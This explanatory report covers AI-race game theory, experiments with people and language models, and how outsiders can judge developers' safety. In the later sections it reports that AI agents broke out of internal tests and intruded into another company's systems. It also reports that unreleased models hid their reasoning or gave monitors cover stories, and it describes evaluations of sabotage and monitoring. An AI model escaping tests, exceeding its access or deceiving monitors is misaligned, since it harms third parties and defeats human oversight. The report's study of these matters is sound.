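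A pause can also become harder to keep the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that stop advancing AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. With more chips, a country that secretly resumes can advance faster, so the other has less time to respond. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a halted leader if it resumed at the start of the pause, but less than six if it resumed two years later. The countries must therefore spend more on monitoring as the pause goes on to deter cheating, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to about 32 months. These figures depend on assumed payoffs, but companies that kept buying chips during a pause would plausibly face the same problem.

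*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* suggests that restraint is possible when the danger is great enough. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that when the winner gains a large enough advantage, rivals race however large the shared catastrophe is. A developer that expects its rivals to cause the disaster anyway has no reason to give up its chance of winning, so the prospect of a larger disaster may not slow it down.

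### A contest for the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much competition speeds up a race among three AI developers. The developers pass through a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. Moving more slowly gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous stage.

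The developers race partly because arriving early improves their chance of winning a commercial prize. A developer a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three are level. They also race because each ignores part of the danger it creates. A catastrophe caused by one destroys the value of all three, but each counts only its own third of the loss.

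Gan expresses this as the smallest reduction in total hazard that justifies another month of delay. If one rule slows all three developers equally, a month of delay costs them only 0.25% in postponed earnings, so it is worthwhile if it removes a hazard of at least 0.25%. A racing developer loses another 2.5% because its chance of winning the prize falls. Its total loss is therefore 2.75%, and because it counts only a third of the benefit, the month has to remove a hazard of about 8.3%.

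| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race, but each counts all the danger from its own research | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Race, but arriving early doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
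| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 69 months apply to the unlimited common rule, which nearly halts capability research rather than slowing it modestly. If every developer also spent 25% of its compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe under a common rule would be 4.1%.

The contest's share of the difference depends on which cause Gan removes first. Taking away the reward for arriving early first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the drop to the common rule's 6%. If developers already count all the danger they create, taking away that reward cuts the risk from 33% to 6%, or 39% of the total drop. The average of the two orders is 65%. Neither cause alone produces such a fast race, because ignoring two thirds of the danger makes every private gain from speed count three times as much.

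The racing row is an input to Gan's model. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, and sets the value of a head start so that they choose to. The size of the prize, the discount rate and the doubling of computing power every six months are also assumptions.

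The results change with the assumed danger. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap, and the average over both orders is 44%. Below about 12%, no value of a head start fits, because postponed earnings and the ignored danger alone would make developers race faster than Gan assumes. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%, though not for a full-speed takeoff. The finding that competitors go faster than they would under a common rule is more reliable than the split between its causes.

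Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord leaves each developer free to choose its speed, so it doesn't slow the race in the model. Audits could still lead developers to do more safety research. If each used 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The drop isn't larger because the developers feel safer and put all their remaining compute into capability research. It is still considerable, but the accord doesn't require that much safety work.

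In Gan's model, full openness would slow the race. If every developer published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger that its own research added, so they would settle at the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### If one developer slows down alone

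If only one of Gan's three developers adopts the near-halt that the common rule requires, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This 18-point drop is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. The two rivals slow down a little because the prize is large compared with what they would have to lose even without it. If the prize were small enough, a modest slowdown by one developer would make the others speed up.

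Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about what one developer can achieve alone. In their model, each developer divides its resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, if one developer can convincingly commit to moving more carefully, its competitors should slow down as well, and all may end up better off. Developers in Gan's model also respond, but too little to replace a common rule. Both results depend on other developers believing the commitment, and a developer could find it profitable to break its commitment.

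Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also explain why developers might race even when they expect to be worse off for it. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, more of it goes towards speed, and once the market is large enough, achieving powerful AI has a negative expected value for the companies competing to build it. They continue because, as Dziuda told UChicago Harris, a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. A developer that warns the public while still racing may therefore be sincere.

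### What a reputational sanction would change

These models leave out customers, employees and investors who might think less of a careless developer. Any effect of reputation must therefore be inferred, but the formulas allow some rough estimates.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a sanction could make racing less profitable. With a hazard of 2%, racing is worth 14.3 and pacing 10. For pacing to last, outsiders would have to take about 30% of a racing developer's profits for as long as it stayed above the threshold. With a hazard of 8%, pacing is already worth more than racing without any sanction, so outsiders only need to give each developer a reason to expect restraint from the other. A good reputation might do that.

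The effect of a sanction also depends on how it works. If customers become less willing to switch to whichever developer is fastest, each developer gains less from its own progress and loses less from its rival's. Suppose *α* falls from 20% to 14% and *β* from 10% to 4%. The lower cut-off stays at 5%, so developers facing a 2% hazard still race, because both find it profitable. The upper cut-off falls from 10% to 7%, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium when the hazard is 8%. Customer loyalty could therefore prevent a race at that hazard, which neither developer wants.

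Outsiders may be better placed than rivals to punish a breach when progress is hidden. A rival that starts racing as soon as it discovers the breach must wait until its own new models are ready, while customers can refuse the offending product immediately. In the version with a lag, the cheat earns nothing from its secret progress before release, so a prompt boycott could affect all the profits from it. This argument fails if customers don't recognise that the product is unsafe, or if the hidden model is valuable inside the company, for instance because it speeds up research.

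In Gan's model, the most useful sanction would reduce the reward for arriving early. Buyers might do this by insisting on evidence of safety before switching to a new leader. Halving the value of a head start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. A sanction that made each developer take into account all the danger from its own research would lower it to 33%, but outsiders would need to measure that danger. Pressure to spend more on safety would help less than it appears to, because developers would respond by racing faster.

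A sanction that reached only one of the three developers could do little more than restrain that developer, and the risk would still be 57% even if that developer almost stopped. Public pressure tends to fall on companies that depend on public trust. If their rivals don't depend on it, the pressure may slow the developers that were already the most careful and leave most of the danger in place.

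## Does punishing unsafe play work in models and experiments of the AI race?

Several models of the AI race include punishment. The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, has built a family of them with co-authors since 2019. These models use evolutionary game theory, in which players sometimes copy others who earn more and occasionally try a strategy at random, without assuming that they work out their best strategy in advance. The researchers then calculate which strategies spread.

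### Retaliation in short and long races

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, describe the basic race. Two developers each need a certain number of steps to dominate some field of AI. A safe developer takes one step a round and spends 1 on precautions. An unsafe one spends nothing and takes 1.5 steps. In each round they share a market worth 4 in proportion to their speeds, which gives a developer these payoffs:

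| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plays safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Developer plays unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The first developer to finish also wins a prize of 10,000, or half of it in a tie. But a winner that has played unsafe risks a setback that wipes out all its earnings. The risk is proportional to the share of rounds in which it played unsafe, and the percentages below are for a developer that always plays unsafe.

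If the race takes 100 steps, the prize matters far more than the market. Han and colleagues compare earnings per round, so finishing 1.5 times sooner makes the prize worth 1.5 times as much. Two unsafe developers therefore do better than two safe ones unless the setback risk is above a third. But safe play tends to spread only if it earns more against an opponent that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Against that opponent, a safe developer wins a quarter of the prize on average, while an unsafe one wins three quarters and gets it sooner, so safe play spreads only if the setback risk is above 78%. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, unsafe play takes over even though both developers would be better off playing safe.

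Retaliation doesn't help in a race this short. A developer that plays tit for tat against an unsafe rival falls half a step behind in the first round, before it can copy the rival. Both then move at the same speed, so the developer never catches up and loses the whole prize.

If the race takes a million steps, the prize adds only 0.01 per step, so almost all of the payoff comes from the market. An unsafe developer earns 2.4 a round against a rival that always plays safe, but only 2 against one that copies it. The copier also earns 2, while the rival that always plays safe earns 0.6. With these payoffs, always playing safe spreads only if the setback risk is above 64%, while conditional safety, the copier's strategy, spreads if the risk is above 25%. As with the discount factor, retaliation works only if enough of the payoff is still to come.

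This success is partly an artifact of the model, in which the copier finishes second and so never suffers the setback, however unsafe it has been. If the setback could hit the copier too, conditional safety would spread only above 50%.

Between 25% and 50%, conditional safety spreads even though two unsafe developers would earn more than two safe ones. Han and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. But they measure welfare by the developers' average earnings, so they leave out harm to anyone outside the race.

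The model also includes something close to a reputational sanction. If outsiders discover unsafe play in a round, nobody uses the offender's product that round. In the long race, a 50% chance of discovery is enough for even the strategy of always playing safe to spread, whatever the risk of a setback, because a safe developer gets the entire market whenever customers desert its rival. In the short race, discovery hardly matters. An unsafe winner gets about 160 from sales and 10,000 from the prize, so losing every customer until the finish would reduce its winnings by less than 2%.

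A boycott would matter in the short race if it also threatened the prize. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) point out in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* that a vaccine developer can't collect its prize until it has shown that the vaccine is safe, while the winner of an AI race can usually release its product without that proof. In the model, losing everything to a boycott would have the same effect as losing it to a setback. With a 60% setback risk, safe play would spread if buyers also boycotted about 45% of the unsafe winners that escaped a setback.

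Adding rivals makes the short race worse, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others. Who competes with whom also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated the game on networks and found that unsafe play became less common in both short and long races when a few developers had many more competitors than the rest. A regular grid, in which every developer has the same number of competitors, made almost no difference. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by concentrating on the few developers with the most competitors. This approach may help less with frontier AI, where a handful of companies all compete with one another.

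### Slowing an unsafe rival down

If copying a rival comes too late, a developer might try to hold the rival back. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds a punisher to the short race. The punisher always plays safe, but if its rival played unsafe in the previous round, it slows the rival down and loses some speed itself. In practice, a company could punish a careless rival by reporting it to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to work with it.

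The table shows what happens in a race of 100 steps if punishment slows both sides by the same amount. A negative speed means a developer loses ground it had gained.

| Speed each side loses | Punisher's speed | Offender's speed | Setback risk above which punishers tend to displace unsafe players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 72% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
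| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 33% |

The punisher never beats an unsafe rival at these levels. Punishment works because it slows the race so much that the offender's prize is worth little per round, while two punishers who meet play safe and share the prize at normal speed. It can therefore reduce unsafe play even when it sets the punisher back as much as the offender, whereas in ordinary social dilemmas it must set the punisher back only a little.

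It is hard to imagine a company punishing a rival this way. In the third row, it would have to stop its own progress to cut its rival's speed by two thirds. With more than two developers in the race, a third could overtake both.

Punishers also tend to disappear when they succeed. If everyone plays safe, nobody has to punish, so safe developers that never punish do just as well and can replace the punishers by chance. Unsafe play can then return, which makes punishing worthwhile again.

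Punishment that slows the offender much more than the punisher has a different drawback. Suppose punishing slows the punisher by 0.3 of a step and the offender by a full step. The punisher then moves at 0.7 and the offender at 0.5, so the punisher wins. Punishment now spreads even in much of the range where the developers would earn more by taking risks, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. A company that could win this way would also have a selfish reason to accuse its rivals of carelessness. The law also limits what rivals may do to each other.

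Developers could instead speed up safe rivals, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. This does better against unsafe players than ordinary safe play only if it speeds up the recipient more than it slows the helper. Helpers stay rare because safe developers that accept help without giving any always earn more. But helpers can still displace unsafe players before safe developers that give no help displace the helpers.

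Where safe play needs support, punishment usually reduces unsafe play at least as much as rewards do. But rewards don't suppress profitable risk-taking. Han and colleagues therefore consider rewards the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, but think punishment may work better when the risk is clearly high.

### Punishing only broken promises

Voluntary pledges are another way to avoid over-regulation. Before the race in Han and colleagues' 2021 model, two developers can pledge to play safe. The pledge binds them only if both make it. If one then breaks it, the other developer or an outside institution can slow the offender down. Nobody punishes a developer that refuses to pledge, but those willing to pledge play unsafe against it, so it gains no speed advantage over them.

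With these rules, most developers take risks and refuse to pledge when the risk of a setback is low. At intermediate risk, most pledge, play safe and punish cheats. At high risk, most play safe without pledging. At each level, this behavior is close to what gives the players the highest payoff. Without pledges, when punishing others barely reduces the punisher's own payoff, it suppresses too much risk-taking at low risk. When it reduces that payoff a lot, too much unsafe play remains at intermediate risk.

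The results are similar when an institution does the punishing, and no developer has to bear the burden of punishing another. But if the punishment is weak, some developers promise to be safe and then break that promise. Han and colleagues suggest that damaging the public reputation of these developers could make the punishment effective.

These results assume that a broken promise comes to light within a round and that developers who refuse to promise endanger mainly themselves. If an AI accident could harm the public, exempting companies that refuse to promise from punishment exposes people to the companies that most want to take risks. The payoffs in these models are also invented, because the researchers had no easy access to data on the real race.

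### People in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran a version of the race with people. They recruited participants online and paired them at random, each playing a company. The speeds and payoffs in each round were the same as in Han's original race.

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2. A winner who had played unsafe could then lose everything they had earned in the race. For someone who always played unsafe, the chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser always kept their earnings from the rounds.

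The 338 participants in the main analysis played unsafe an average of 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and neither held. People did not play safer at 90% than at 60%, and their general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict unsafe play.

The higher figure in the 10% group is not good evidence for the first prediction, because the groups differed in more than risk. The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how people in the other groups behaved, and South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% and 43% of the other two. When the analysis controls for nationality and other personal characteristics, the risk level has no significant effect after the first round.

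The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the best predictor of unsafe play was the rival's last move. Among people who had just played safe themselves and were roughly level with their rivals, the odds of unsafe play were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe (a coefficient of about 0.6). Someone otherwise 50% likely to play unsafe would then be about 65% likely to do so.

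The link is weaker and less certain in the preregistered type of analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline. There, the coefficient is only 0.28 and narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the stronger link may therefore come from differences between pairs rather than from reactions to the last move.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker still, despite the paper's title. When both players had just played safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of unsafe play by about a third, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among people who had just played unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, with those further ahead slightly more likely to play unsafe again.

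### Was it punishment?

Players in this experiment who matched an unsafe rival may have been retaliating, but they also gained from it. Switching from safe to unsafe raised a player's own payoff from 0.6 to 2 a round and lowered the rival's only from 2.4 to 2, which was still twice what the rival would have earned if both had played safe. In the truces described earlier, by contrast, mutual unsafe play halved both sides' payoffs, so the threat of it could deter cheating.

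The experiment becomes a dilemma only when the prize and the setback are included. Two people who always play safe can expect 59 points each. Two who always play unsafe can expect 61 in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. In the two higher-risk groups, players therefore do better over the whole race if both play safe, even though they would earn more in each round if both played unsafe.

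Copying is also hard to interpret because the loser is immune to the setback. Suppose someone in the 90% group plays safe once and then copies a rival who always plays unsafe. The copier finishes half a step behind and can expect to keep about 17 points, while the winner, who will probably suffer the setback, can expect only about 12. At that level of risk, copying can leave the loser with more points than the winner, so it needn't reflect a fear of falling behind or a wish to punish. In a real AI race, a catastrophe might also harm the company in second place.

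The experiment shows at most that people tend to match a rival's carelessness, not that the threat of being matched keeps anyone careful. Participants had no separate way to punish each other and no customers to lose, and each pair ran only one race, so nobody had a reputation to protect in a later one.

Ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemmas provide better evidence of retaliation. Fernández Domingos and Han cite a 2018 survey of such experiments by the economists Dal Bó and Fréchette. The strategies people seem to follow most often include tit for tat and similar rules, always cooperating, and always defecting. Many people will therefore answer defection with defection when doing so punishes the other side.

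### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues repeated the race with language models in place of people. They compared how often the models and the people played unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Share of unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
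| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe about as often as people did, but its rival's last move did little to predict its choices. For people and for Claude Sonnet 5, that move was the best predictor. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the setback risk was low and almost never when it was high, whatever its rival did.

Describing the company's executive in the prompt as very tolerant of risk, rather than very averse to it, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The models' choices may therefore reflect the prompt more than how competitors behave.

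The models may also lose track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that isn't in the table. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. A model can therefore produce a plausible series of moves without following the game. The researchers didn't run the full test on the models in the table, and larger models may do better.

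Pham and colleagues also reanalysed the human data and got a coefficient of 0.606 for the rival's last move, compared with 0.607 in the original analysis. This confirms the original calculation, but it isn't new evidence about people because it uses the same participants.

### Reputation compared with other mechanisms

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to make cooperation serve each player's interests, again with language models as the players. Six models were told to maximise their own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The results are on a scale from 0%, what the players would earn if everyone defected, to 100%, what they would earn if everyone cooperated.

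| Mechanism | How it works | Score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation with longer histories | Partners change each round, and players see a partner's recent record and the records of its earlier partners | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation | Partners change each round, and players see only a partner's own recent record | 32% | not calculated |
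| Repetition | The same players meet again and remember recent rounds | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | Players can let a mediator choose for them, and its choice depends on who else has done so | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | Players can agree to binding payments that depend on what each does | 80% | 100% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more gradually replaced those that earned less. Without any mechanism, this selection eliminated most of the little cooperation there was. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it made cooperation almost universal, because models that cooperated with one another then earned the most.

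Reputation worked poorly, even though in theory it could have supported full cooperation. Each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, which is more than enough for repetition and reputation to work in these games. The models did punish bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. A good record therefore gave a player no advantage, so there was little reason to build one. Showing the models more history made them slightly less cooperative.

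If customers and recruits treated AI developers this way, they would shun a company after a scandal but favor a careful one no more than an unknown one. People may not behave this way. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment in which people were more generous to a stranger than to someone who had helped them. But that experiment tested whether receiving help makes people help others, not whether people reward a good record.

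The leading AI developers repeatedly face the same few rivals, so their situation is closer to repeated play than to play with a series of new partners. Mediation and contracts did better still, but they require a mediator all the developers trust or an authority that can enforce payments between them, and rival developers mostly lack both. The games were also much easier to monitor than the AI race, because players always received an accurate record of recent moves.

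## Can anyone tell which developers are careful?

The language models in *CoopEval* always saw an accurate record of a partner's recent moves. A real developer's customers, recruits and rivals have to piece together its record from what the company publishes, what it lets outside evaluators report, and what its staff reveal.

| What a sanction would depend on | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|
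| How capable the developer's internal models are | Released models, and results it chooses to announce |
| How much care it takes | Selected test results, but rarely what it spends on safety |
| What has gone wrong | Incidents it noticed and disclosed, or that a victim noticed |
| Whether it keeps its promises | Conduct covered by the few promises precise enough to check |

Sometimes the developer doesn't know either. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of internal tests and got into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand what it meant until an audit in July, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who has the power to stop an AI company.

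### Models the public hasn't seen

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Mills cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a cover story. Some insiders think the companies can fix this, while others want them to stop training new models.

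The sources are anonymous and Mills doesn't quantify the gap, but other events make a large one believable. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied the sources' account in the replies Mills printed. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage.

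A hidden capability can do harm before its developer releases it, as the Hugging Face attack shows. Fudenberg and Koh's model with a release lag is too optimistic here, because in it such a capability harms nobody until release. Customers who judge a developer by its products are judging older systems than the ones that may be the most dangerous.

### What developers publish about themselves

Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Some also publish risk reports about the company as a whole. Rivals read these closely. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) explains that competitors find it legally and socially awkward to share details in private, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish. But the documents seldom contain enough detail for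 a rival to copy a method and see whether it works. Cotra, who works at the nonprofit evaluator METR, also thinks companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove.

Anthropic's risk reports show how much can depend on access to the private version. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what the February report said about AI speeding up AI research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. One problem was a survey on the use of the models, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

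Anthropic's August report acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, but the public version said the speed-up was still less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public statement was defensible, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the estimate was to double. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

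That criticism was possible only because Anthropic wrote a report and let METR see the private version. A developer that publishes nothing gives reviewers less to criticise, so counting critical reviews would be a poor way to tell who is careful.

Outside tests can be just as hard to compare. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. They could read the full written reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5, so a clean result for GPT-5 would be weaker evidence than one for the other models.

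### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators used to test mostly finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access like an employee's.

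In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to such access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Musk wrote "Dario is right", while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details still needed work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a narrower exercise from early in the year, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally.

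Anthropic started first. For its earlier review of the February report, METR used a version containing five passages that the public version omits, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

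*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but the company can redact the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason in a race, but it leaves readers relying on METR's judgment. Readers at least know they are doing so, because METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

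OpenAI began its programme on 16 November, when it named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on that announcement, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Known terms |
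|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and how well its monitors work | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | Whether internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
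| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

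Critics told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that this is not what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell the company before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint may well keep quiet. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz calls the assessors credible and is glad to see them there at all, but he too thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

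There are also doubts about the evaluators themselves. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access at will, and the two organisations are socially close. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company, but that rule doesn't cover friendships. Still, METR's reviews in May and November were not what one would expect from a captured evaluator. It is harder to answer the objection from Rosenbacke and colleagues that evaluators can look and warn but can't stop anything. Amodei now wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, which could at least make them harder to remove.

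For someone choosing between developers, the main weakness of METR's and Apollo's reports is that they won't show which company is safer, because the two groups are investigating different questions at different companies with different access.

### What the law makes developers disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and to publish a report with each new frontier model. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

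The definition of such an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, the developer has to report it only if it meets another criterion, such as the model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore not have to report an agent that escapes a test and breaks into another company's servers. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, though they must explain the redactions. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic takes in every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

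The EU's AI Act has larger penalties. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $16.8 billion a quarter, 3% would be about $2 billion. But the Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the market, and it is less clear how far it applies to models that a company doesn't release.

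Most of the incident information these laws produce goes to officials in confidence. Officials can use it to support a fine, but customers and graduates choosing between job offers never see it.

### Scorecards

Published scorecards are meant to give outsiders a simpler comparison. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. For the December 2025 edition, the institute gathered information on 35 indicators, from safety testing to whistleblowing policies, using public sources and companies' answers to a questionnaire. A panel of eight experts graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+; Google DeepMind got C; xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek got D; and Alibaba got D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

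Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the highest grades in the index, then disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The grades may have been too generous. But companies score higher in the index for being open, and open companies are also the most likely to disclose an incident, so these disclosures don't show that Meta or xAI was safer.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed scoring guide to assess public evidence that 16 companies had kept the eight promises they made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

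A zero in that study means the researchers found no public evidence that the company protects its weights. The company might still have excellent security and keep quiet about it, partly because details could help a thief. The scores also depend on what each company promised, and a vague promise is easy to keep. Such scorecards are therefore better at identifying which developers disclose their practices than which are careful. If customers used them anyway, developers would have a reason to publish more, which would be useful, but developers could also improve their scores without changing how they train a model.

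### When staff speak out

Employees see more than these documents contain. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads tests of Anthropic's alignment work and stayed at the company, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Such statements are credible partly because they can damage the speaker's career. But the speakers mostly condemn the whole race. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, might have been able to compare them, but he warned about both.

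On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later, the researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

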